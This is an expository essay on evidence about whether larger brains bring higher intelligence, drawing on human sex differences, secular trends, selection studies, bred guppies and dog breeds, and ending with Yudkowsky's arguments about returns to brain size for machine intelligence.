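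## Women and men, and people with unusually large brains

Men have larger brains than women on average, yet the two sexes have about the same average IQ. This is the simplest objection to the idea that larger brains are more able. In the nineteenth century, the French anatomist Paul Broca found that men's brains weighed about 10% more than women's and inferred that women were less intelligent, although he had no test to check this. *Intellectual Differences Between Boys and Girls, 35 Years of Evolution in France* (Grégoire, 2024) reports that when psychologists began testing children in the early twentieth century, American girls scored slightly higher than boys from age 5 to 13.

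### The difference in volume

*Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain* (Ritchie, Cox and colleagues, 2018) compared scans of 2,750 women and 2,466 men from UK Biobank. *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants* (DeCarli, Maillard and colleagues, 2024) measured intracranial volume, leaving out the lowest part of the skull, in 3,226 people from a study that has followed residents of a Massachusetts town and their families since 1948.

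| Measure | Sample | Women | Men | Men's larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter | UK Biobank | 597 cm³ | 643 cm³ | 8% |
| Total brain volume | UK Biobank | 1,116 cm³ | 1,234 cm³ | 11% |
| White matter | UK Biobank | 519 cm³ | 590 cm³ | 14% |
| Intracranial volume | Framingham | about 1,201 cm³ | about 1,356 cm³ | 13% |

DeCarli and colleagues report the gap of 155 cm³ for Framingham, and the two averages are calculated from that gap and the overall mean. A review, *Pain mechanisms in the transgender individual*, puts the difference in brain size at 9 to 12% in both children and adults. The sexes overlap a lot, and if we picked a man and a woman at random from the UK Biobank sample, the woman would have the larger brain about 16% of the time.

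### The gap that the slope predicts

In UK Biobank, men's brains are on average 118 cm³ larger than women's, which is about one SD of total brain volume. A difference of one SD goes with 3.6 IQ points if the correlation between brain volume and IQ is 0.24, and 4.5 points if it is 0.30. If the same relationship holds between the sexes, men should score higher than women by roughly that much on average.

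Strictly, the prediction should use a slope measured within each sex, because a slope from a mixed sample already reflects any gap between men and women. Nave and colleagues' slopes for women and men average 0.12 SDs of score per 100 cm³ of volume, including fluid. For Framingham's gap of 155 cm³, the predicted difference is 2.8 points, or 3.5 after correcting for the test's unreliability.

These figures assume that the whole slope is causal. If only about half of it is, as the sibling and genetic studies suggest, men's larger brains should put them only about 2 points ahead.

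### Gaps in test scores

Some samples do show a gap of the predicted size. In Ritchie and colleagues' sample, men scored 0.18 SDs (2.7 IQ points) higher than women on UK Biobank's two-minute reasoning test. *Sex differences in brain size and general intelligence (g)* (van der Linden, Dunkel and Madison, 2017) reports that among 900 young adults from the Human Connectome Project, men scored about a quarter of an SD (nearly 4 IQ points) higher than women on g.

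Both teams concluded that brain size mediates the gap, meaning it accounts for the gap statistically. Ritchie and colleagues attributed more than 82% of the difference in reasoning scores to volume or surface area. But a mediation model essentially multiplies the gap in volume by the slope of scores on volume, and compares the result with the gap in scores. In this sample the correlation between volume and reasoning was about 0.18, so a gap of one SD in volume predicts a gap of about 0.18 SDs in scores, which is what the researchers found. The predicted and observed gaps would match just as well if men had scored higher for an unrelated reason, such as more schooling in mathematics.

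Other samples show no gap. Grégoire compared boys and girls in the French samples used to set the norms for four editions of the Wechsler test. Boys scored 0.19 SDs, or about 3 points, higher on the 1981 edition, but there was almost no difference among the 1,049 children who took the 2016 edition. With that many children, the 95% confidence interval around a gap of zero would be about 1.8 points either way. *Sex/gender differences in general cognitive abilities* (Giofrè, Toffalini and colleagues, 2024) also found that males and females had similar general intelligence, using an Italian version of a test that involves no language.

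If girls mature earlier, comparing children could miss a male advantage that appears later. Grégoire describes a meta-analysis of 57 studies of Raven's matrices in which males scored about a quarter of an SD higher from age 15. But Raven's uses only one kind of puzzle, and Grégoire also cites a study of 10,475 people who took five varied tests, in which the sex difference in g was almost zero.

Burgaleta, Head and colleagues (2012), in *Sex differences in brain volume are related to specific skills*, reported that the sex difference in brain volume was related to spatial and verbal skills but not to g. Their sample had only 100 people, so the result is weak evidence here. Even with equal numbers of men and women, their estimate of a sex gap would be uncertain by about 6 points either way, so they could easily have missed a gap of 4 points.

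Studies disagree about sex differences in g. *Age and Sex Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Cognitive Abilities* reports that most of the studies it reviews found higher g in males, while others found higher g in females. Volunteer samples make the comparison harder. Only about 5% of the people UK Biobank invited took part, and the men who did may be unrepresentative in ways the women aren't. Ritchie and colleagues themselves note that representative studies have found no average difference in general ability.

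### Did test makers balance the sexes?

One reply to the objection is that equal average scores are uninformative, because test makers chose items that would make the averages equal. This is partly true. Grégoire confirms that Lewis Terman and David Wechsler, the makers of two early tests, left out some tasks they considered unfair to one sex.

Grégoire thinks the effect was marginal. Seven of the 11 parts of Wechsler's first test came from tests that the US Army used on recruits in 1917, and the army had no obvious reason to balance the sexes. Grégoire also advised on the recent Wechsler tests and reports that their developers did not want to drop tasks on which women might do worse. Grégoire has a stake in the tests, but the results fit this account. The 2016 French edition still has tasks on which one sex does better, with girls ahead by 0.31 SDs on processing speed and boys by 0.18 SDs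 on a task about balancing weights.

The choice of tasks can still change the total score a little. If a test averages five kinds of ability that correlate at 0.5, and girls lead by 0.31 SDs on one and score the same as boys on the rest, girls would lead by about 1.2 IQ points overall. Dropping that one ability from the test would remove the lead. A choice like this could hide a good part of a 2-point gap, but not most of a 4-point one.

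### Does a thicker cortex make up for a smaller brain?

Nave and colleagues suggest that other features of women's brains, such as cortical thickness, may compensate for their smaller volume. Ritchie and colleagues found that women had a thicker cortex in 47 of 68 regions, by 0.22 SDs on average.

That is far too little to close the gap. Moodie and colleagues found that each additional SD of average thickness was associated with only 0.073 SDs more g. An advantage of 0.22 SDs in thickness would therefore correspond to about a quarter of an IQ point, and an advantage twice as large to only half a point. The difference in thickness is also uncertain, since DeCarli and colleagues found none between the men and women of Framingham.

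Ritchie and colleagues also looked at the brain's wiring, and their results don't support the idea of compensation. Women's fibres varied more in direction, but people whose fibres varied more scored slightly lower on both tests. Some other feature might compensate, perhaps one that scans can't detect, but nobody has shown that it exists.

### Does the extra volume serve a larger body?

Men are also taller, and a larger body may need more brain tissue to control it. If the extra tissue handles movement and touch, it shouldn't improve scores on pattern-completion questions.

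Height accounts for some of the difference in volume, but estimates of how much vary widely. Adjusting for height cut the gap in Ritchie and colleagues' data from 1.41 to 0.42 within-sex SDs. The remaining gap is about 3% of brain volume and predicts a difference of only about 1.5 IQ points. The adjustment may be too large, because fitting a single line through men and women together attributes to height the effects of everything that differs between tall men and short women, including sex itself.

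The Framingham data imply that height explains less of the difference between men and women. People born in the 1970s were 1.6 inches taller than those born in the 1930s. In a model that already included sex, adjusting for height reduced the difference between the two groups' intracranial volumes by about 10 cm³, or roughly 6 cm³ per inch. Men were 5.5 inches taller than women, so at that rate height would explain about 34 cm³, or a fifth, of the 155 cm³ difference between them.

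Some evidence also counts against the claim that brain volume linked to body size does not raise test scores. If the claim were true, then of two people of the same sex with equally large brains, the shorter one should score higher, because less of that brain would be used to run the body. In Nave and colleagues' data, the taller one tended to score slightly higher. Childhood nutrition may explain this, so the result doesn't refute the claim, but test scores still don't support it.

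### How much the objection is worth

Chance determines a child's sex, much as it determines which genetic variants the child inherits. Sex could therefore serve as a powerful variant in Mendelian randomization, because it shifts brain volume by a whole SD. Dividing the sex gap in scores by the sex gap in volume would give a causal effect of about zero for the French children of 2016 and about 0.25 SDs per SD for the Human Connectome Project.

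The method works only if sex affects scores solely through brain volume. But sex also affects hormones, the speed of maturation, how adults treat a child and what the child chooses to study, and influences like these can easily move scores by 2 or 3 points. The French gap shrank by nearly 3 points in 35 years, and it is hard to see how brain size could have caused this. In Framingham, at least, the sex gap in intracranial volume was no different for later generations.

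Equal scores are therefore weak evidence against the modest return of 16 IQ points per doubling that the sibling and genetic studies suggest. At that rate, men's 11% larger brains would put them only about 2 points ahead, which something else could offset. Equal scores are better evidence against very steep returns. If doubling a brain added 100 points, men would be about 14 points ahead, and none of the replies comes close to explaining why a gap that large doesn't appear.

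### Megalencephaly

A few people have brains much larger than sex differences could explain. Doctors usually diagnose megalencephaly when a person's brain volume is more than two SDs above the average for their age and sex, a threshold that would be about 16% above average in UK Biobank. A large head isn't enough for the diagnosis, because it may contain extra fluid instead of extra brain tissue.

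As a group, people with megalencephaly score below average on intelligence tests, though a difference of 3.6 to 4.5 points per SD of brain volume would predict an IQ of about 107 to 109 for someone whose brain is two SDs larger than average. Many have epilepsy, autism or an intellectual disability. Some, often from families with large heads, develop normally.

This is weak evidence about normal returns to size, because the condition changes much more than size. In some cases a mutation leaves a growth signal permanently switched on, so the developing brain makes too many cells or oversized ones, and some of them settle in the wrong place. In certain metabolic diseases the brain swells because its cells fill with material they can't break down, which adds volume without adding neurons. These are cases of pleiotropy, since the gene that enlarges the brain also damages it, but their effect is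 the opposite of the kind that might inflate the genetic estimates.

Doctors also see an unrepresentative group of people with unusually large brains. If brain volumes follow a normal distribution, about one person in 44 has a brain more than two SDs above average. Most of these people are healthy and never have a reason to get a scan.

Disorders could also make returns seem to disappear at the top of the range. Suppose one person in 2,000 has a disorder that enlarges the brain by an average of three SDs, with the usual spread around that average, and lowers IQ to an average of 70. For everyone else, each SD of volume is associated with 3.6 more IQ points. People more than two SDs above the average volume would then have an average IQ of about 108. Among those more than three SDs above, nearly one in six would have the disorder, and the average IQ would be about 105, compared with 112 without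 the disorder.

Nave and colleagues noticed that the link between brain volume and test scores weakened at extreme volumes. Abnormal brain development probably explains little of this weakening, even though they expected the link to fail in people who had it. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than average, and the researchers had already dropped 48 scans for poor quality or obvious abnormalities and another 366 that looked too different from the rest.

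### Larger brains and higher scores in later generations

Average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries over the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. In the United States the rise was about 3 IQ points per decade, according to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* Brains seem to have grown over part of the same period. DeCarli and colleagues compared brain scans, taken at ages 45 to 74, of Framingham participants born in the 1930s and those born in the 1970s.

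| Measure | Born in the 1930s | Born in the 1970s | Change, adjusted for age and sex | Change, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intracranial volume | 1,234 cm³ | 1,321 cm³ | +7% | +7% |
| Cortical grey matter | 493 cm³ | 504 cm³ | +2% | +11% |
| Cortical surface area | 1,933 cm² | 2,222 cm² | +15% | +2% |
| Cortical thickness | 2.34 mm | 1.85 mm | −21% | +1% |

The first two columns of figures are adjusted averages. White matter grew by 8% after adjustment. The growth in intracranial volume remained at about 6% after a further adjustment for height, so people getting taller doesn't fully explain it.

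The intracranial result is the most trustworthy, because the others depend heavily on the adjustment for age. People born in the 1930s were 65 or older when they were scanned, and those born in the 1970s were 48 or younger, so the two groups did not overlap in age. The model's estimate of the effect of ageing therefore relies on people born in the decades in between. That estimate implies that the cortex gains about 11 cm² of area with each year of age, which is implausible in people whose brains are shrinking. This implied gain accounts for most of the 15% rise in area.

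When DeCarli and colleagues compared only people aged 55 to 65, those born in the 1950s had 1.7% more intracranial volume than those born in the 1940s. The differences in grey and white matter were small enough to be due to chance.

The growth in brain size is too small to explain the rise in scores. At 3 points per decade, scores would have risen by 12 points over the four decades. A 7% increase in volume predicts a rise of about 3 points if the whole slope is causal and 1.6 if half of it is. If brain growth caused all 12 points, the return would be about 120 points per doubling of brain volume, nearly four times the steepest estimate consistent with the correlation of 0.30.

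Michael Woodley of Menie, Flynn and others reached a similar conclusion from brain weights, according to TU Chemnitz's press release *When the Brain Grows, the IQ Rises*. British men's brains gained 52 grams over 80 years and women's gained 23 grams. German men's brains gained 73 grams over 99 years and women's gained 52 grams. The researchers estimated that this growth added between 0.08 and 0.2 IQ points per decade, about 13% of the British rise in scores and 3% of the German one. The German share is less certain, because the press release gives the rise as 6.1 points in total between 1956 and 2008, which would make the share about 15%. The 3% seems to come from treating that total as a rate per decade. These shares all assume that the link between brain size and IQ is entirely causal.

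Even that small contribution isn't established, because changes such as better nutrition and fewer childhood infections could have raised scores and enlarged brains separately. Schooling can also raise scores without enlarging the skull, and the share of Framingham participants with some college education rose from 30% among those born in the 1930s to 63% among those born in the 1970s.

Memory scores in Framingham rose too. DeCarli, Pase and colleagues (2023), in *Secular Trends in Head Size and Cerebral Volumes*, estimated that growth of the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories, accounted for only 5 to 7% of the improvement in recalling a story. Women in the study had smaller hippocampi than men but remembered more.

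Head size and scores don't always change together. Eichelberger, Chaouch and colleagues (2024), in *Secular trends in physical growth, biological maturation, and intelligence*, followed 236 Swiss children born between 1978 and 1993. Head circumference showed no clear trend at any age, but IQ rose by 0.54 SDs per decade of birth among four-year-olds, and fell by 0.54 SDs among nine-year-olds and 0.60 among 14-year-olds. The sample is small and the youngest children took a different test, so the exact figures are doubtful, but changes that large would need some cause other than head size. The researchers also cite a study of military conscripts in which scores kept rising between 1980 and 1993, after height had stopped increasing.

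The rise in scores between generations also follows a different pattern from the differences in scores within a generation. Brain volume is related mainly to g, so if brain growth had driven the Flynn effect, the tests most closely related to g should have shown the largest gains. *To g or Not to g?*, which uses data on 1,187 American children tested between 1957 and 1999, found no such regular pattern. Scores on the nonverbal parts of the Wechsler test rose more than their relation to g would predict, and scores on the verbal parts rose less.

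## How little human brains vary in size, and animals bred to vary more

Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, and brain volume doesn't vary much more than that among people of the same sex. In Ritchie and colleagues' UK Biobank sample, total brain volume had a standard deviation of 90 cm³ among women and 98 cm³ among men, which is 8% of the average for each sex. If volumes follow a normal distribution, a woman at the 1st percentile has a brain of about 907 cm³ and a woman at the 99th about 1,324 cm³. For men, the figures are 1,005 and 1,462 cm³. In both sexes, the larger brain is 1.46 times the size of the smaller one. Pooling women and men raises this ratio only to about 1.54.

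Other samples show nearly the same spread in brain volume. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* (Sandu, Waiter and colleagues, 2022) reports volumes for 166 young adults in Mysore, India, and 238 people in their sixties in Aberdeen, Scotland. *The evolution of human intelligence and the coefficient of additive genetic variance* (Miller and Penke, 2007) averages 11 earlier scan studies with 2,717 people.

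| Sample | Women, mean (SD) | Spread | Men, mean (SD) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, aged 44 to 77 | 1,116 (90) cm³ | 8.0% | 1,234 (98) cm³ | 8.0% |
| Aberdeen, aged 60 to 66 | 1,002 (84) cm³ | 8.4% | 1,122 (92) cm³ | 8.2% |
| Mysore, aged 20 to 22 | 998 (85) cm³ | 8.5% | 1,127 (89) cm³ | 7.9% |
| 11 earlier studies | 1,180 (100) cm³ | 8.5% | 1,317 (106) cm³ | 8.1% |

Differences in the software the studies used partly explain why their averages differ, but hardly affect the percentages. Shrinkage in old age doesn't seem to add much variation, since the young adults in Mysore vary about as much as the older volunteers.

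A ratio of 1.46 is just over half a doubling. A correlation of 0.30 implies a rate of 33 IQ points per doubling, so people at the 1st and 99th percentiles of brain volume would differ by about 18 points on average. The causal estimate from the sibling and genetic studies is 16 points per doubling, which would make the difference about 9 points. For comparison, people at the 1st and 99th percentiles of IQ differ by 70 points.

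### Selection for an average brain

Miller and Penke wanted to know whether natural selection had made human brains so similar in size. Most theories of human evolution assume directional selection for larger brains and higher intelligence, in which more is better. Under stabilizing selection, individuals at either extreme leave fewer descendants than those near the average.

To find out which kind had acted on brain size, they calculated its coefficient of additive genetic variance. This is the spread that genetic differences alone would produce, as a percentage of the average. "Additive" means that it counts only genetic effects that simply add up, which are the ones parents reliably pass on. The formula is:

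coefficient = 100 × (SD / mean) × √heritability

The standard deviation of human brain volume is 8.2% of the mean, and its heritability is 0.89. Multiplying 8.2 by the square root of the heritability gives a coefficient of additive genetic variation of about 7.8. This coefficient can't be calculated for IQ, because IQ has no natural zero, so the researchers used brain size instead.

Traits under directional selection often vary a lot, even though selection removes the inferior variants. These traits tend to depend on many genes, any of which can mutate, so new mutations keep restoring the variation. Miller and Penke reanalysed a survey of sexual traits in animals and found a median coefficient of 9.9 for ornaments under directional selection, such as the size of a great tit's chest badge, and 2.8 for sexual traits under stabilizing selection.

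By that standard, 7.8 suggests directional selection. But most of the ornaments were measured as lengths, and volumes vary about three times as much as lengths in percentage terms, because an object that is 1% longer in every direction has about 3% more volume. Compared with other volumes and weights in the human body, the brain's coefficient is low:

| Trait | Spread between people | Heritability | Coefficient |
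|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 8% | 0.89 | 7.8 |
| Lung capacity | 16% | 0.41 | 10.2 |
| Body weight, young Australians | 17% | 0.84 | 15.2 |
| Knee cartilage volume | 21% | 0.73 | 17.5 |
| Kneecap volume | 24% | 0.70 | 20.0 |
| Thyroid volume | 35% | 0.50 | 24.7 |
| Volume of the heart's left ventricle | 32% | 0.68 | 26.6 |

(Miller and Penke's discussion gives higher figures for some organs, including 31.7 for the heart, but these don't match their own formula.)

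They concluded that brain size has been under stronger stabilizing selection than the size of any other organ they could find data for. Measurements of about 1,900 adults in India fit this conclusion. The coefficients for head length and breadth were between 3.1 and 3.4, while those for face height and nose breadth were between 5.7 and 8.8.

A low coefficient is weak evidence of stabilizing selection, though. Miller and Penke presume that most other organs are under strong stabilizing selection too, since a thyroid or a heart can be too large as well as too small. If so, stabilizing selection is compatible with coefficients from 8 to 27, and the brain's low value could have some other cause. The coefficients for brain and lungs also differ only slightly, and the brain figure may be too low because people who volunteer for scans probably vary less than the public. Miller and Penke acknowledge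 that these coefficients may reveal less about past selection than most evolutionary geneticists believe.

### Why average might be best

Miller and Penke leave open several explanations for how little human brains vary in size. One is that a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. In one study from Zaire, 6.9% of women giving birth for the first time needed an emergency caesarean because the baby's head didn't fit, and before surgery existed, a similar share may have died. Those deaths would have limited head size however useful a larger brain was.

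Alternatively, the brain may be like the eye, whose parts must match each other to work well, so that any large departure from the usual size does harm. Or genetic variants for larger brains may have helped men but harmed women, which would preserve genetic differences without changing the average. Miller and Penke themselves suggest that brain size is a poor guide to the evolution of intelligence. They think selection did favour intelligence, and that the variants affecting both brain size and intelligence may be a small and unusual subset of those affecting intelligence.

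Stabilizing selection keeps a trait near the point where the benefits and drawbacks of a small increase balance. If extra brain tissue was dangerous at birth and needed a lot of energy, brains could have stopped evolving to be larger while each addition still brought a large gain in ability. If those drawbacks were small, the gain must have been small too. The narrow range of human brain sizes is compatible with both, so we can't tell from it whether returns to size are steep or weak.

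### A weak correlation can be enough for evolution

Van Valen argued in 1974, before anyone had scanned living brains to study this, that estimates of brain weight were useless for predicting a person's intelligence. He thought the true correlation between brain size and intelligence might still be as high as 0.3, partly through a direct effect of size. Natural selection on intelligence would then be enough to explain how quickly human brains had grown.

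Both claims can be true because evolution adds up small average differences over many generations. Geneticists estimate how far selection on one trait changes another with this formula, in which h² is heritability:

change in volume = selection on intelligence × √(h² of intelligence × h² of volume) × genetic correlation

Suppose people who become parents score 1.5 IQ points, or 0.1 SDs, above the average of their generation. With heritabilities of 0.5 for intelligence and 0.9 for brain volume, and the genetic correlation of 0.24 that Jansen and colleagues found between them, average brain volume would rise by 0.016 SDs per generation. One SD is about 8% of volume, so the rise would be 0.13%. Nobody could detect such a change between parents and children. But if it continued and new mutations kept the SD at about 8% of volume, brains would triple in size in about 850 generations, or 21,000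 years.

According to Miller and Penke, our ancestors' brains took about two million years to triple in size, roughly a hundred times as long as in the example. Selection for intelligence must therefore have been much weaker, or the disadvantages of larger brains must have cancelled most of its effect. We would expect a slow average rate if brain size spent most of that time near a limit.

The calculation doesn't depend on larger brains causing higher intelligence, because selection on intelligence would enlarge brains even if the genetic correlation came entirely from genes that affect the two traits separately. Selection on intelligence may not have been needed, since Van Valen thought that selection on birth weight might also have been strong enough to explain the growth in brain size.

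*Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution* (Hawks, 2011) reports that average brain size fell rapidly in human populations during the last 10,000 years. Hawks considered whether brains had shrunk only because bodies had, but argued that selection had favoured smaller brains. If so, the disadvantages of larger brains outweighed their benefits for a time. This could happen if food became scarcer, even if larger brains were as useful as before.

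### Widening the range by pooling women and men

If human brains vary too little for size to explain much, the correlation between brain volume and test scores should be stronger in groups whose brains vary more. Combining the sexes widens the range of volumes but doesn't reliably strengthen the correlation. In Sandu and colleagues' Indian sample, brain volume correlated with g at 0.29 among women and 0.15 among men. Pooling everyone increased the spread of volumes from about 8% to 10%, yet the correlation fell to 0.12, because women had smaller brains but scored slightly higher on average. In Aberdeen, brain volume correlated with scores on tests taken at age 11 at 0.38 for women, 0.14 for men and 0.16 for everyone together.

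Samples this small can't give precise correlations, but the reason the correlation fell applies generally. A wider range of brain sizes strengthens a correlation only if the added differences in size relate to ability in the same way as the ordinary ones. A fair test needs animals whose brains differ in size but are alike in most other ways.

### Guppies bred for brain size

Biologists in Sweden selectively bred guppies, a small freshwater fish, for larger and smaller brains relative to body size. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* describes the procedure. The researchers set up three separate populations, each with 75 pairs descended from wild guppies from Trinidad. After each pair had bred, they killed the parents, weighed their brains, and compared the weights with those expected for the fish's body size. In every population, they founded a large-brained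 line with offspring of the top quarter of pairs and a small-brained line with offspring of the bottom quarter. After two generations of selection, relative brain size differed between the lines by 9.0% in females and 7.7% in males.

In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) tested whether the large-brained fish learned better. They hung a card with two symbols at one side of a tank and a card with four at the other, and always put food beside the same number. Later they showed the cards without food and noted which side each fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose the correct number more often than small-brained females (p = 0.006).

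The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. In later work on the same lines, large-brained females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks. The experiment therefore supports the idea that brain size can stay near an average because extra brain tissue takes a lot of energy, even when it improves learning.

The 9% difference between the guppy lines is only slightly more than one human SD, so the lines don't show what happens over a wide range of sizes. They are more useful as evidence about causes, because the researchers chose parents by brain size without looking at ability and kept all the fish in similar tanks. If the large-brained fish learn better, the reason should be brain size or something genetically tied to it.

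### Objections to the guppy experiment

The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the number task had measured learning ability, because small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to connect the symbols with food. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish got no other food and had all eaten every day. In a separate test with 24 females, large-brained fish were no keener to eat an unfamiliar pellet than small-brained fish were.

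Healy and Rowe also suggested that large-brained fish might simply prefer four symbols to two. When the researchers tested untrained fish from the same lines, they found no clear preference (p = 0.192). This makes an inborn bias less likely, but a non-significant result doesn't rule one out.

A harder problem is that selection for brain size can also change other traits. According to *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, the large-brained guppies also had more proactive personalities. Bolder fish might explore more and so find the food sooner, even if they are no better at learning. Selective breeding can't rule out this kind of pleiotropy any more than the human genetic studies can.

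There were only three large-brained and three small-brained lines. Fish in the same line share recent ancestors, so chance could give a whole line an advantage unrelated to brain size. Even if all three large-brained lines had outperformed all three small-brained ones, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 20, and testing more fish from each line would not change this. The original analysis allowed for differences between the lines, but with so few of them it could do so only roughly.

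### Later tests of the same fish

A single task is weak evidence of general ability, so the researchers tried others. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) put males in a maze with females as the reward, because males care less about food. Large-brained males learned the route faster.

The results were more mixed in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* (Boussard, Buechel and colleagues, 2020), which studied 96 females from the seventh generation. By then the lines differed more. In the fifth generation they had differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. Each fish learned to find food under either a red or a yellow disc. After 30 trials the researchers moved the food to the other colour, and they repeated the switch ten times.

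Brain size made no clear difference to learning the first colour. On the last day of that stage, large-brained fish chose correctly 98% of the time and small-brained fish 93%, a gap that could easily be chance. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since both scores were close to perfect. When the correct colour was switched, large-brained fish learned the new one faster. But neither group learned to expect the switches, which would have let them adapt more quickly each time, and both got worse with repeated switches.

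Large-brained fish also made more mistakes on the first trial after most switches. Boussard and colleagues interpret this as better memory, since the fish went back, after a two-day break, to the colour that used to be correct. This is plausible because the two groups had done equally well on the last day before the break. A test in which better memory led to more correct answers would be stronger evidence.

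All these experiments used the same six guppy lines, so they can show that the advantage extends to other tasks but can't rule out an accident in how the lines were founded. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello told National Geographic, in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, that she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted similar research on mammals such as mice. Boussard and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which mice bred for larger brains did better than small-brained mice on a reversal task. Together, the evidence makes it fairly likely that brain size, or genes closely tied to it, has some effect on performance, but it doesn't give a gain per doubling of brain size to compare with the human estimates.

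### Dog breeds

Dogs vary much more in size. Daniel Horschler and colleagues compared 7,397 purebred dogs from 74 breeds in a 2019 study, which the University of Arizona describes in *Do Bigger Brains Equal Smarter Dogs?* Owners tested their dogs at home, following instructions from Dognition.com. Average body weight ranged from 3.4 kg in the smallest breed to 59.8 kg in the largest, nearly an 18-fold difference.

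Dogs' brains vary much less than their bodies. A 32 kg golden retriever had 627 million neurons in its cortex, 46% more than a 7.45 kg dog with 429 million. If neuron number rises with body weight at the same rate across all breeds, the largest would have about twice as many neurons as the smallest, though this is a rough guess from two dogs. By comparison, human brain volume spans just over half a doubling between the 1st and 99th percentiles.

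Larger-brained breeds did better on two of the ten cognitive tasks. They were more likely to remember where someone had hidden food one to two and a half minutes earlier. They also waited longer before taking food that their owner had forbidden, especially when the owner wasn't watching. Both tasks draw on executive function, the abilities used to hold information in mind and control impulses.

| Ability | Did larger-brained breeds do better? |
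|---|---|
| Remembering where food was hidden | Yes |
| Resisting forbidden food | Yes |
| Following a pointing arm | Slightly, but not clearly after allowing for training |
| Trusting a pointing arm over their own memory | More likely to, but not clearly after allowing for training |
| Inferring where food must be | No |
| Reasoning about physical causes | No clear difference between breeds |
| Following a pointing foot | No |

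The other three tasks measured eye contact, yawning in response to a person's yawn, and whether dogs relied on memory or smell. Brain size didn't predict results on any of them.

People with larger brains tend to do better on reasoning tests, but the two reasoning tasks given to dogs showed little sign of an effect. The tasks may have been poor tests, or size may help dogs mainly with memory and self-control. Either way, the study doesn't show that a larger brain raises a dog's general intelligence.

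The researchers also could not separate brain size from body size, because they had estimated each breed's brain weight from its body weight. They repeated the analysis for 27 breeds using skull measurements and again found links between brain size and both memory and self-control. But large dogs also have large skulls, so some other difference between large and small dogs could still explain the results. Training could be one, since owners of larger-brained breeds were more likely to have taken them to obedience classes, but the links remained after the researchers adjusted for how much training owners reported.

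Dog breeds' brains also differ in more than overall size. Functional Dog Collaborative's *Variation in Neuroanatomy Across Dog Breeds* describes a brain-scan study that identified six networks of regions whose relative sizes vary between breeds. People have bred dogs to hunt, herd and guard, which may have changed their brains and behaviour. The researchers adjusted for how closely related the breeds were and checked the effect of the breeds' traditional roles, but they had no scans of the dogs they tested.

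The dog results can't directly show whether a wider range of brain sizes produces a stronger correlation, because much of the analysis used breed averages. Averaging removes individual differences, which inflates correlations. Suppose brain size correlated only 0.10 with memory among individual dogs, and all the remaining variation in memory was among dogs of the same breed. With 100 dogs per breed, the correlation between average brain size and average memory would be about 0.71. For a fair comparison with people, researchers would need to measure both brain size and ability in individual dogs.

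### What the narrow human range explains

The animal studies do not test the prediction that the correlation would be stronger if brain size varied more, but a narrow range still lowers a correlation mathematically. If human brain size varied by 16%, as lung capacity does, instead of 9.5% for both sexes together, and nothing else changed, its correlation with IQ would rise from 0.30 to 0.47. Brain size therefore explains only a small share of IQ differences in large part because human brains are so similar in size.

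The narrow range of human brain sizes is no reason to raise the estimate of 33 IQ points per doubling, because the slope formula already divides by the spread of brain volumes. Very steep returns would also still be detectable within that range. If doubling a brain added 100 IQ points, volume would correlate about 0.77 with IQ within each sex, even with a spread of only 8%, which is far higher than any large study has found.

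Human data still can't show whether test scores would keep rising at the same rate up to a doubling of brain size. The guppy lines don't vary enough in brain size to help. The dog breeds may span a doubling of neurons, but they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of size.

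## Yudkowsky and Millidge on what the correlation says about larger minds

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which machines cleverer than people would design still cleverer machines. Whether one could happen depends partly on how much ability a machine gains from extra hardware, and brains are one of the few sources of evidence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, put the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.3 and warned that childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites might explain it. Later sibling comparisons make it unlikely that family diet explains the whole correlation, but they can't rule out infections that affect only one child.

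Yudkowsky put more weight on two simpler observations, one about a single genius and one about people whose brains are 25% larger than average.

### John von Neumann's brain

Other great scientists regarded the mathematician John von Neumann as the cleverest of them all. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann was far more than twice as productive as an average person but did not seem to need a brain twice the average size. He cites no measurement of von Neumann's brain, though people would surely have noticed a head large enough to hold one that size. He concludes that factors other than brain size can greatly increase scientific productivity without much extra brain tissue.

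That is right, but it doesn't settle the returns to size. Suppose von Neumann's IQ was five SDs above average. With a correlation of 0.30, people with that IQ should have brains 1.5 SDs (0.30 × 5) above average, which is about 14% larger. The prediction is the same whether size causes all of the correlation or none of it. At 33 IQ points per doubling, size alone could have put von Neumann five SDs ahead only if his brain was nearly five times the average size. No healthy human brain is close to that size, so exceptional people must owe most of their ability to something else, even if doubling brain size would help a lot.

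### A brain 25% larger

Yudkowsky also argues that a 25% larger brain can't automatically produce superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, because some people already have brains that large. With UK Biobank's spread of 9.5%, between one person in 250 and one in 100 has a brain at least that large, depending on the shape of the distribution.

The argument is sound, but the correlation gives a tighter limit. If size were the only cause of differences in IQ, the correlation would be 1, and the slope formula would give 7.3 SDs, or 109 points, per doubling. A 25% increase would then add about 35 points. Returns couldn't be steeper unless larger brains usually came with some disadvantage that hid their benefit. With the observed correlation of 0.30, the same increase would add 11 points, and with the causal estimate of 16 points per doubling, it would add 5.

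This is weak evidence about the effect of doubling brain size, which would take slightly more than three successive increases of 25%. We can observe only the first increase in living people. The next two might add 5 points each, less if returns diminish, or far more if some ability appears only above a certain size. There is no evidence for such a threshold, but we couldn't find one by studying people whose brains are only 25% larger.

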